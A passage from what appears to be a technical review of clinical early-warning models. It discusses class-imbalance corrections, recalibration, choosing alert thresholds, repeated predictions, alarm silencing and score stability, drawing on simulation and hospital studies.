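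The formula works only if the resampling is random within each class. This rules out SMOTE, because synthetic patients change the likelihood ratio. The model must also be well calibrated on the balanced data. If it has overfitted to 49 copies of each event, its predicted risks may be too extreme, and multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor won't correct that. The prevalence in the formula must be that of the ward where the hospital will use the model, counted in the same units (patients or prediction times). Focal loss needs a different inverse because the shift it causes varies with the risk.

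Even when the conditions hold, a large w makes the corrected risk sensitive to small errors in the balanced model's output. With w at 999, an output of 98% converts to a corrected risk of 4.7%, and 99% converts to 9.0%.

Recalibration estimates the correction from data. The researcher takes patients whom the model didn't train on and fits

logit(p) = a + b × logit(q), where logit(q) = log(q / (1 − q))

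The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and a negative value means that predicted risks are too high overall. The calibration slope is the value of b when both are estimated, and a value below 1 means that predicted risks are too extreme. Adjusting only the intercept corrects predictions whose odds are all wrong by the same factor, but it does not correct the slope. If the slope is 0.25, two patients whose predicted odds differ by a factor of 16 have actual odds that differ by a factor of 2.

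Also fitting the slope solves that problem if there are enough events to estimate it. But neither the formula nor this kind of recalibration changes the ranking of patients by predicted risk, so neither can restore discrimination lost when undersampling discarded data.

### Simulations and clinical datasets

The first thorough test of these corrections used logistic regression. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, 3 to 24 predictors and a prevalence of 1%, 10% or 30%. They ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 simulated patients. In every scenario, the median AUROC was at least as high without a correction as with undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. Undersampling often reduced the AUROC, most of all when events were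 rare. With 2,500 patients and a prevalence of 1%, undersampling left an average of 25 patients with the event and 25 without to estimate the effects of up to 24 predictors.

The size of the miscalibration closely matches the derivation, which gives a calibration intercept of −log((1 − π) / π), or −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8 for prevalences (π) of 1%, 10% and 30%. At these prevalences, the corrected models had median intercepts of at most −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7. Recalibration brought the intercepts back to almost zero, but SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling also made the predicted risks too extreme.

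The researchers then predicted which of 3,369 women with a tumour near the ovary had cancer. About 20% did, and every model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80. At a threshold of 50%, the uncorrected logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%, while the corrected models had sensitivities of 69% to 75% and specificities of 74% to 78%. Lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19.2%, the prevalence in the training data, brought its sensitivity and specificity into the same ranges. At higher thresholds, using the corrected models would have done more harm than good. For example, if doctors had referred every woman whose predicted risk was above 30%, the harm of unnecessary referrals would have outweighed the benefit of the cancers found, given the relative weights that a 30% threshold implies.

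In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) examined whether corrections help more flexible models. They combined six algorithms with four corrections and with no correction, giving 30 models. They tested these in 18 simulated scenarios with a prevalence of 50%, 20% or 2%, drawing 2,000 datasets for each. The table below shows median results for four of the algorithms at a prevalence of 2%, with eight predictors and about 1,800 training patients. The calibration slope is in brackets. A support vector machine fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

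| Algorithm | No correction | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 (0.90) | 0.82 (0.54) | 0.84 (0.72) | 0.84 (0.62) |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.84 (0.96) | 0.80 (0.14) | 0.80 (0.16) |
| Random forest | 0.78 (0.63) | 0.82 (1.18) | 0.81 (0.53) | 0.80 (0.48) |
| XGBoost | 0.82 (0.84) | 0.79 (0.52) | 0.76 (0.25) | 0.78 (0.22) |

The support vector machine and the random forest ranked patients better after every correction. Lowering the threshold could not have produced this gain, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Undersampling even improved both models' calibration slopes. However, no corrected model ranked patients better than plain logistic regression, so using logistic regression instead would have worked at least as well. XGBoost, the most popular of the flexible models in early warning research, ranked patients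 worse after every correction.

Carriero and colleagues also recalibrated all the models, but adjusted only the intercept, so a calibration slope of 0.25 stayed at 0.25. They fitted the adjustment on the same simulated patients they used for testing, which should have made the corrected models look better than they were. Even so, the only corrections that sometimes outperformed no correction were undersampling with the support vector machine or random forest, and oversampling with the random forest.

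They repeated the comparison on 34,098 patients in MIMIC-III, predicting death within 90 days of admission to intensive care from 13 measurements taken in the first 24 hours. Every correction made the models overestimate risk. The four resampling methods reduced discrimination for every algorithm except the support vector machine, and the uncorrected random forest had the best discrimination overall. The models were trained on only 976 patients, 166 of whom died, so this result is weak evidence about large hospital datasets.

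The broadest evidence from real patients comes from Andersen and colleagues, who retrained published models on ten clinical datasets, changing only the balance of the training data. The datasets covered 605,842 patients, with prevalences from 1.9% to 34.9%. Oversampling lowered the median AUROC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome (0 or 1), so higher is worse. It rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. For comparison, perfect balancing would raise the Brier score in the three-group cohort from 0.018 to 0.133 without changing the ranking. A model that gave everyone in that cohort a risk of 2% would score 0.020.

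Their calibration intercepts make it possible to check the derivation on real data:

| Outcome and model | Prevalence | Intercept from the formula | No correction | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
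| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The formula is accurate for undersampling in all five cases and for logistic regression with any correction. It overstates the shift for gradient boosting after oversampling or SMOTE, probably because a flexible model can draw tight boundaries around the copied or synthetic events and leave other patients' risks almost unchanged. In the model of death within 48 hours, the calibration slope fell from 0.87 to 0.66 after oversampling, which supports this explanation. Applying the inverse formula to that model would make its predicted risks far too low.

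That model, which updates the risk of death every 24 hours in intensive care, is also the closest of the ten to an early warning system. Its AUROC was 0.89 without a correction and 0.88 with any of the three. Its AUPRC fell from 0.43 to 0.42 with oversampling or SMOTE, and to 0.39 with undersampling.

The only clear gain in AUROC came when undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest that predicted low blood glucose in the eICU hospitals. AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 in the same comparison, so the ranking probably improved among lower-risk patients, which would not have improved the alerts.

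One of the baselines meant to be uncorrected may already have been corrected. About 3% of patients died of cardiovascular causes, and the logistic regression for this outcome had an intercept of −3.30 on the original data. This is close to the −3.4 that full balancing would produce, so the training code may already have included class weights. If it did, the corrections would look less harmful in that dataset than they were.

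### Studies that found gains

*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)* (2023) gives a more favourable view of resampling. It compares several algorithms for predicting unplanned readmission of urology patients within 30 days, using undersampling, four ratios of SMOTE and the related method ADASYN. For most algorithms, resampling significantly raised AUROC, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, and positive predictive value, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.86. The models overestimated risk, but the study argues that they could still be useful when doctors only need to separate patients at very low risk from those at very high risk.

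These gains are far larger than any in Andersen and colleagues' ten datasets. The Brier score also improved although the models overestimated risk, which is hard to explain because balancing normally makes the score worse. Resampled patients in the test data could explain both results. For example, if half of the test patients had the event, the model in the cohort would have a positive predictive value of 89% instead of 14%. Synthetic patients in a test set can also closely resemble patients in the training set, which raises AUROC. If the test data did keep the true prevalence of the event, the result would be a real exception.

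Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, tested more fairly whether corrections do more than move the threshold. For every model, with or without a correction, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on validation data. They predicted death in intensive care in MIMIC-III, where 6.6% of patients died, and used models including BERT, a pretrained transformer for text, to classify sentences that may describe a drug's adverse effect. The gains from corrections were small on both tasks and on X-ray classification. The results are averages of five runs.

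| Model and data | F1: no correction | F1: oversampling | F1: class weights | AUPRC: no correction | AUPRC: oversampling | AUPRC: class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MIMIC-III | 0.677 | 0.617 | 0.590 | 0.739 | 0.664 | 0.644 |
| Random forest, MIMIC-III | 0.755 | 0.764 | 0.770 | 0.822 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Feedforward network, MIMIC-III | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.723 | 0.737 |
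| Bidirectional LSTM, text | 0.567 | 0.565 | 0.551 | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.550 |
| BERT, text | 0.743 | 0.780 | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that oversampling and class weights help powerful models. The evidence is strongest for BERT, whose F1 rose by 0.037 with oversampling. Each model had its own best threshold, so the gain did not come only from moving the threshold. The evidence is weak for patient records, where oversampling raised the feedforward network's F1 by 0.007, well below the standard deviation of 0.031 between runs, and lowered its AUPRC. Undersampling and SMOTE lowered F1 for every model they were tried on.

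The MIMIC-III task is also unlike early warning, because Chen and colleagues averaged each patient's measurements over time and included the length of stay, which Uddin and colleagues' earlier graph model also included. Chen and colleagues did not report calibration.

Sadanandan's LSTM for hourly warnings in intensive care is a closer match. It uses focal loss with γ = 2. Sadanandan first set α to 0.25, which weighted events a third as much as other prediction times and led to poor sensitivity. Raising α to 0.75 weighted events three times as much as other times, and Sadanandan calls this change essential for AUPRC.

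If so, the gain was more than a shift in the threshold, because AUPRC covers all thresholds. But the paper reports no AUPRC for the lower setting and does not compare focal loss with plain log loss. Sadanandan also made the regularisation, which limits overfitting, a hundred times stronger than in the first experiments. The result may therefore show only that giving the rare class less weight is a mistake, and it doesn't establish that giving it extra weight is better than weighting the classes equally.

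These settings worsen calibration because they train the model to predict about 29% for a patient at the average risk of 2.8%. The model's predicted risks differed from observed frequencies by an average of 21 percentage points. Its Brier score was 0.076, worse than the 0.027 it would get by predicting 2.8% for everybody.

Sadanandan then applied temperature scaling, which divides every patient's log odds by the same number, here 0.26. This turns a risk of 30% into 3.7% but leaves 50% at 50%, so it is better suited to correcting the pull towards 50% caused by focal loss than the shift caused by class weights. The Brier score improved to 0.030, still slightly worse than the constant prediction, even though Sadanandan had chosen 0.26 using the test data.

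### Pretraining and contrastive losses

Self-supervised pretraining, the first step in building a foundation model, addresses the shortage of events by learning from records without outcome labels. Every patient therefore contributes equally, whether or not they had the event. Researchers then train the network on labelled outcomes with ordinary log loss. This leaves the prevalence in the training data unchanged, so the method does not itself shift predicted risk.

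*As easy as APC* applies this to irregular records. A recurrent network predicts the values at the next time step from a patient's earlier series, and the loss includes only values that staff measured. The researchers pretrained a GRU and a GRU-D this way, then used them to predict death in hospital on PhysioNet 2012, where 14% of patients died. With class weights in all cases, pretraining raised AUPRC from 0.514 to 0.535 for the GRU and from 0.531 to 0.551 for GRU-D. The gains were larger on simulated series with severe imbalance and many missing values. These are averages of only three runs, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

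A contrastive loss acts on the network's internal representation of each patient. It pulls some pairs of patients together and pushes others apart. Kaneko and Inoue (2026), in *No More False Alert*, designed one to reduce false alerts when predicting whether a nursing home resident will be unwell the next day. In each training batch, they pull detected and missed events towards each other, do the same for false alerts and correct non-alerts, and push detected events away from false alerts. The total loss is

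loss = (1 − λ) × log loss + λ × contrastive loss

with λ at 0.7. Their data cover 247 residents over 90,407 days, of which 0.95% were followed by a day on which staff noted a symptom such as fever. A feedforward network with class weights issued 142 alerts on the test data, and 7 were right. With the contrastive loss, it issued 85 and 11 were right, so positive predictive value rose from 4.9% to 12.9%. Oversampling gave 4.0%.

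Four additional true alerts are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the model still missed about 95% of the events. When Kaneko and Inoue repeated the experiment on five parts of the data, its positive predictive value averaged 9.5% with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, though it was higher than with any other method each time. When they set the thresholds so that the contrastive and ordinary models had the same sensitivity, the differences in positive predictive value were small. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from issuing fewer alerts, which a higher threshold would also achieve. AUPRC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose from 0.032 to 0.045.

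### Evidence on deep sequence models

Very few of these results come from networks that process a patient's measurements in order. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested only logistic regression, Carriero and colleagues tested no neural networks, and the feedforward network in Andersen and colleagues' study used answers to a telephone survey.

Baj and colleagues tested a convolutional network on 207,521 raw ten-second electrocardiograms, 12.5% of them from people who developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, within five years. When they undersampled the training data to equal classes, the network's AUROC fell from about 0.795 to 0.777, while AUROC barely changed for XGBoost and logistic regression. Balancing leaves only about a quarter of the recordings, and the network needed large amounts of data. Without balancing, its AUROC was 0.75 with 10,000 recordings and 0.80 with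 150,000. With the largest training set, undersampling raised the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 1.4 to 17 percentage points.

*As easy as APC* includes a small, direct test of class weights in pretrained networks for irregular clinical series. Adding the weights lowered AUPRC from 0.541 to 0.535 for the GRU and raised it from 0.541 to 0.551 for GRU-D. Both changes are within the variation between runs, and AUROC changed by 0.001 in each case. On the other real dataset, from an app that tracks menstrual cycles, the researchers combined pretraining with oversampling and class weights because they thought the more severe imbalance made this necessary.

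Balancing the training data greatly raised the AUROC of Guo's network for predicting death in MIMIC-IV. This is the main result in favor of correcting class imbalance, but it is weak evidence because most of the gain also appeared when Guo balanced only the record lengths.

Abdelhay, Shatnawi and colleagues (2025) have begun a larger review, described in *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*. They plan to combine studies from 2009 to 2024 and to analyse deep learning separately. In their initial screening, fewer than one in ten studies reported any measure of calibration, so they will be better able to judge whether corrections improve ranking than how much the corrections distort predicted risk.

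Deep sequence models could still benefit from resampling in ways that these studies would miss. Putting more events in each small training batch might help a network learn sooner, although its predicted risks would then need correcting. Resampling might also affect how a model responds to dangerous readings, which can be measured with constructed patients but not with AUROC.

To test whether class weights or focal loss improve on plain log loss, researchers could train the same recurrent network on hourly records with each of the three, tuning the learning rate and training time separately. They would then recalibrate all three models on patients kept out of training and compare how many events each finds at the same number of alerts. For now, plain log loss with a suitable threshold is the better starting point. A correction is worth keeping only if it improves AUPRC in patients with the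 true event prevalence and the predicted risks are still accurate after recalibration.

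## From a risk score to an alert

To choose a good alert threshold for a model's predictions, a hospital also has to decide how much harm a false alert does and how much good a true one does.

### A threshold from harm and benefit

Let C be the harm of a false alert, such as wasted staff time and unnecessary treatment, and let B be the benefit of a true one. For a patient with risk p, an alert has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. It is worth sending if

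p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + B)

If a true alert does 19 times as much good as a false one does harm, then B = 19C and the threshold is C / 20C, or 5%. Applied to the three risk groups in the cohort of 10,000 admissions, that ratio gives these totals:

| Alert threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Benefit minus harm, in units of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (alert for everyone) | 200 | 9,800 | −6,000 |
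| 2% | 160 | 1,840 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 100 | 400 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 5% threshold does best, although it misses half of the events. (Dividing the last column's total benefit by B and by the number of patients gives the net benefit.)

The formula needs calibrated risks. If a hospital applied the 5% threshold to the uncorrected output of the balanced model, all 10,000 patients would trigger an alert.

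B includes only the difference that the alert makes. An alert brings little benefit if the patient would have done badly anyway or if a nurse had already noticed the problem, and none if nobody responds. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) simulates a sepsis watch list and assumes a 60% probability that a physician assistant checks on a flagged patient. If this response rate cut B from 19C to 11.4C and left C unchanged, the threshold would rise from 5% to 8%.

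Few hospitals have good estimates of B and C. A practical substitute is to ask clinicians how many false alerts they would accept to catch one more event, then check whether the choice of model changes over a range of plausible answers.

### Thresholds used in practice

Many researchers use a threshold of 0.5, often because it is the software's default. That threshold is right only if a false alert does as much harm as a true alert does good, which is rarely plausible when the alert prompts a bedside check.

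Others choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, which can also be written as

F1 = 2 × true alerts / (alerts + events)

F1 is twice the number of correct alerts divided by the number of alerts plus the number of events. Adding an alert for a patient with risk p raises the numerator by 2p on average and the denominator by 1, so F1 improves only if p is more than half the current F1. If the risks are calibrated, the best threshold for F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the model can reach. This threshold depends on the model and the prevalence, but not on how much harm missed events and false alerts cause. A hospital that installed a more accurate model would usually get a higher threshold, even if false alerts were no more harmful than before.

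Sadanandan used this rule for the deterioration model that combines an LSTM with radiology reports. At the chosen threshold of 0.47, the model caught 26.6% of the events with a positive predictive value of 25.1%, or about three false alerts for each true one. The F1 is 0.26, so the equivalent threshold on calibrated risks would be about 13%. Using that threshold implies that a true alert is worth roughly seven false ones, although nobody deliberately chose that ratio.

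A third approach is to fix the sensitivity. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) did this at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the validation of Epic's updated model that Yang and colleagues cite. They set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, the threshold ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare. At the same sensitivity, Michigan had about seven false alerts for each true one, while Oregon Health & Science University had about three.

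The meaning of a fixed sensitivity also depends on which events are counted. On the developer's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those cases as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Hospitals can instead fix the number of alerts. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* describes a workflow in which one physician assistant monitors the watch list and can follow only a limited number of patients per shift. Fixing the number of alerts keeps the workload manageable, but the effective threshold changes from day to day. Suppose staff can check five patients a day. If ten patients have a 20% risk, five of them go unchecked. If only two do, and the next three have a 4% risk, staff check those three as well, although the 5% threshold would not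 flag them.

Hardt and colleagues suggest alerting on a change in risk, because many hospital patients are at high risk throughout their stay and their doctors already know it. In their example, an alert requires the predicted risk of death to have risen by at least 50% and to be above 0.2. They measure the rise from the predicted risk 12 hours after admission, when they assume the doctor has finished rounds. A rise from 0.15 to 0.23 triggers an alert, but a rise from 0.40 to 0.55 does not. A patient whose risk starts above 0.67 can never trigger one, so this rule depends on staff already watching the sickest patients closely.

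### How prevalence changes the value of an alert

The cohort's original model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The next table keeps both fixed and changes only how many of the 10,000 patients have the event.

| Prevalence | Events | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% | 1.1 |
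| 2% | 200 | 160 | 980 | 14% | 6.1 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 995 | 3.9% | 24.9 |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly all patients are free of the event in every row. The true alerts fall from 800 to 40. In terms of odds, the relationship is

PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

where PPV is the positive predictive value and π is the prevalence. Here the last factor is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so an alert always multiplies the odds of the event by 8. To keep a positive predictive value of 47% at a prevalence of 0.5%, the model would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

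In real hospitals, sensitivity and specificity change with the mix of patients. Among the encounters that Wong and colleagues analysed, sepsis was less common at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at Michigan (1.8% against 4.1%), yet the positive predictive value was higher (20% against 13%). Specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. The median stay at MetroHealth was about five hours, so many of its patients were probably easy to recognise as low-risk. A hospital therefore can't calculate its false alert rate from its own prevalence and another hospital's sensitivity and specificity.

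### Repeated predictions

A model that updates every hour makes 120 predictions during a five-day stay, and each one could trigger a false alert. If each prediction had a specificity of 99% and errors were independent, 70% of patients without the event would have at least one false alert (1 − 0.99^120). Keeping that share to 10% would require a specificity of 99.9% per prediction. In practice, the share would be lower than 70% because consecutive predictions for the same patient tend to be similar.

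Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much a model's results depend on whether they are counted per patient or per prediction. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the 31,951 hospitalisations they studied at three Boston-area hospitals. Epic's updated model ran silently and produced a score every 15 minutes, and a score of 25 or more counted as an alert.

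| | Per hospitalisation | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The first column uses each patient's highest score in the 8 hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if the patient did not develop it. False alerts earlier in the stay of a patient with sepsis are therefore not counted. The second column compares the highest score of the past two hours, taken every hour, with whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

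Wong and colleagues found a similar gap in positive predictive value, which was 13% to 26% per encounter but only 2% to 4% per prediction with a 4-hour horizon. Their AUROC per prediction was much better, at 0.75 to 0.86. Part of the difference may arise because all four of their sites tuned the model locally and the Boston hospitals did not. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated performance separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results, so the model's score could not benefit from sepsis usually beginning early in the stay.

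Counting alerts per hospitalisation misses repeated alerts, and counting per prediction records a single long-lasting warning many times, so neither method measures how often staff are interrupted. The number of interruptions depends on what the system does after its first alert.

### Silencing rules

Most alert systems suppress further alerts for a while after each one. In *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), the warning system circEWS suppresses further alarms for 30 minutes. If the patient has a circulatory failure and recovers during that time, the system can sound again after 25 minutes. The *P-WIN deployment* in a children's intensive care unit updates its prediction of critical deterioration every 30 minutes and suppresses further alerts for 12 hours. Its threshold is the one that gave 80% sensitivity on older data.

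Silencing alarms changes the measured performance as well as the workload. Researchers often report event recall, the share of events preceded by at least one alarm within the horizon, and alarm precision, the share of alarms followed by an event within the horizon. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) points out that one event can have several true alarms. Suppose a model makes a prediction every 5 minutes with an 8-hour horizon. One patient's risk stays above the threshold for the 8 hours before a circulatory failure, and another's stays above it for an hour with no failure afterwards. Without silencing, the model raises 96 true alarms and 12 false ones, so its precision is 89%. If silencing leaves one alarm per patient, precision falls to 50% and event recall stays the same.

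| Silence after an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 12 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Event recall is 100% in each case. Precision is worst with the longest silence, but staff receive 2 alarms instead of 108, and the first warning comes at the same time.

Silencing repeat alarms raises precision if false alarms last longer or recur more often than true ones. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) reports that silencing, which it calls snoozing, can often improve precision considerably without losing recall. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026), simple threshold rules had a mean F1 of 10.5% with a 2-hour silence, 18.2% with 4 hours, 23.4% with 6 hours and 34.3% with 12 hours. If two models use different silencing periods, a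 difference in their scores could therefore reflect the periods more than the models.

Muting alerts for a long time can also hide a new problem. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for 8 hours after each one, AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis suppressed the alerts that would have come closer to onset. The drop may overstate the harm if the analysis treated muted hours as hours without a warning, because a nurse who received an alert at 09:00 may still be watching the patient at 13:00. A safer rule would send a new alert during the muted period if the patient's risk rose much further.

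The opposite fault is an alert that never switches off. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) warns that crediting an active alert with every later event can give a high score to a system that is always on. The study therefore counts new activations and reports the total and false activation rates alongside sensitivity and precision.

### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between the first alert and the event. For correctly flagged patients, the median was 2 hours in Tuttle and colleagues' study and ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across Wong and colleagues' four sites. An alert two hours before the event may come too late to change treatment, because the clinicians surveyed about sepsis labels would, on average, have started antibiotics well before then.

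Very long lead times can also be misleading. At Oregon, a quarter of the correctly flagged patients had their first alert more than 81 hours before sepsis. Some of those alerts were probably false alarms that happened to precede an unrelated infection. Lowering the threshold produces more of these false alarms and makes the lead time look better. Lead time is easier to interpret if researchers exclude alerts that come before the prediction horizon and also report the number of false alerts.

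### Kidney-injury models since 2019

DeepMind's 2019 model for acute kidney injury was an early large-scale test of deep learning for this kind of alert. DeepMind used the records of 703,782 adults from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A recurrent network processed each record in six-hour blocks and predicted kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. It caught 55.8% of all episodes in hospital and 90.2% of those in which the patient later needed dialysis, with two false alerts for every true one.

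About half of the false alerts occurred during admissions that did include a kidney injury, often because the alert came more than 48 hours before the injury or after it had begun. An early alert might still help, but one after the injury has begun gives staff little new information. The model's results come from past records, so they do not show whether its alerts would have improved care.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, tested newer networks in a simulation of continuous monitoring, with a new prediction every 12 hours in the three days before the injury. They trained the networks at one Korean hospital and tested them there, at a second Korean hospital and on MIMIC-IV. In the usual test at a single time point, a convolutional network had the best AUROC (0.961), while a transformer scored 0.924. In the simulation, however,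 at a threshold of 0.5, the transformer raised only 1.5 to 2.4 alerts for each true case, and the convolutional network raised 17.6 to 564.

This is strong evidence that AUROC at one time point does not predict alert burden, but weaker evidence that transformers are better. The networks' scores were not calibrated, so a threshold of 0.5 meant something different for each. In the usual test, the researchers used a threshold of 0.622 for the convolutional network, which gave a positive predictive value of 61%. The figure of 564 alerts per true case is also far worse than chance. Kidney injury occurred in at least 4.9% of admissions at every site, so alerting for every admission would produce at most about 21 alerts per true case, if the simulation kept the same prevalence. The shortened records may have looked very different from those the convolutional network was trained on.

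### CAREBench and unstable scores

A risk score that repeatedly crosses the threshold can turn an alert on and off without any real change in the patient. CAREBench, a benchmark that Keoliya and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures this instability as well as discrimination. Two of its six tasks use EHRShot to predict potassium above 7 mmol/l and glucose below 3 mmol/l. Two use MC-MED to predict sepsis and the onset of a fast pulse, low blood pressure or low oxygen in patients whose vital signs were normal on arrival. Two use MIMIC-IV to predict intensive care transfer and death. The prediction horizons range from 1 hour for the blood tests to 12 hours for death.

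The researchers compared XGBoost and a random forest, which received summaries of up to 30 common measurements, with small versions of Mamba and the transformer GPT-2. They also tested a forecasting version of GPT-2, which predicts the next entries in the record one by one and estimates the risk from them. They prompted Qwen3-32B, a general language model, to write down a risk between 0 and 1 without training it on the task. The table gives AUROC.

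| Task | Prevalence | XGBoost | Random forest | Mamba | GPT-2 | Forecasting GPT-2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | 4.0% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Low glucose | 5.9% | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Abnormal vital signs | 13.2% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Sepsis | 3.6% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Intensive care transfer | 9.0% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
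| Death | 12.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

No model was best throughout. Qwen predicted death best, but it also received the latest radiology report, which the tree models did not. The best AUPRC for sepsis was only 0.09, so any threshold that caught a useful share of cases would produce many false alerts. For death, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.81 but an F1 of zero at the threshold of 0.5, so it flagged none of the patients who died.

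To measure stability, Keoliya and colleagues froze each model and added or removed measurements at the end of a patient's record. They then averaged the rate of change in risk over all pairs of times t and t′ that were no more than 10 minutes apart:

L = average of |f(t) − f(t′)| / |t − t′|

where f(t) is the predicted risk at time t. With time in hours, a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 in 10 minutes contributes 0.05 / (1/6), or 0.3. A lower L means a steadier score. They also counted flips, the number of times a patient's risk crossed 0.5 in either direction. Each cell below gives L and then the average number of flips per patient.

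| Task | XGBoost | Random forest | Mamba | GPT-2 | Forecasting GPT-2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | 0.018; 0.6 | 0.009; 0.6 | 0.017; 1.2 | 0.022; 1.7 | 0.001; 0.3 | 0.282; 2.8 |
| Low glucose | 0.015; 0.6 | 0.007; 0.6 | 0.023; 2.0 | 0.027; 1.7 | 0.001; 0.3 | 0.250; 2.8 |
| Abnormal vital signs | 0.045; 0.8 | 0.026; 0.9 | 0.080; 1.0 | 0.018; 1.1 | 0.103; 2.2 | 0.156; 5.0 |
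| Sepsis | 0.049; 1.0 | 0.020; 1.0 | 0.042; 0.8 | 0.015; 1.1 | 0.000; 1.2 | 0.138; 2.9 |
| Intensive care transfer | 0.001; 0.8 | 0.019; 0.8 | 0.062; 1.6 | 0.063; 1.6 | 0.000; 1.0 | 0.164; 1.4 |
| Death | 0.010; 0.7 | 0.020; 0.8 | 0.028; 1.3 | 0.032; 2.8 | 0.000; 1.0 | 0.304; 1.7 |

Qwen's risks were the least stable on every task, with an L between 1.5 and 13 times that of the next-worst model. It also had the most flips on four of the six tasks. These figures come from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives much higher values of L for Qwen on potassium and glucose (10.7 and 11.7). Qwen is the least stable either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

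Some of Qwen's instability may arise because the researchers had the model generate its answers partly at random, so it could give a different risk for the same record on a second attempt. Averaging several answers, or using the probabilities of the answer symbols as TRIAGE does, might reduce this variation. Qwen3-32B dates from April 2025, and newer models may also behave differently.

A low L alone does not make a score useful, because a model that gave every patient the same risk would have an L of zero. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also penalises score changes that reflect a real change in the patient, a conflict that researchers can examine by testing models on constructed patients. The flip counts also need caution. The random forest averaged 0.8 flips per patient for death, which is hard to reconcile with its F1 of zero unless nearly all the flips were in patients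 who survived or the researchers used a different threshold.

Training can make risks steadier. Hardt and colleagues add a penalty to the loss,

η × Σ (p(t) − p(t−1))²

which grows when consecutive predictions p differ. With η at 0.005, it removed much of the noise in an example patient's risk while keeping the overall shape. It also lowered the predicted risk, so a hospital using this method would need to recalibrate the model before applying a fixed threshold.

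### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that staff pay less attention to alerts after receiving too many that are wrong or unhelpful. The scoping review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts from vital-sign monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. In some studies, staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

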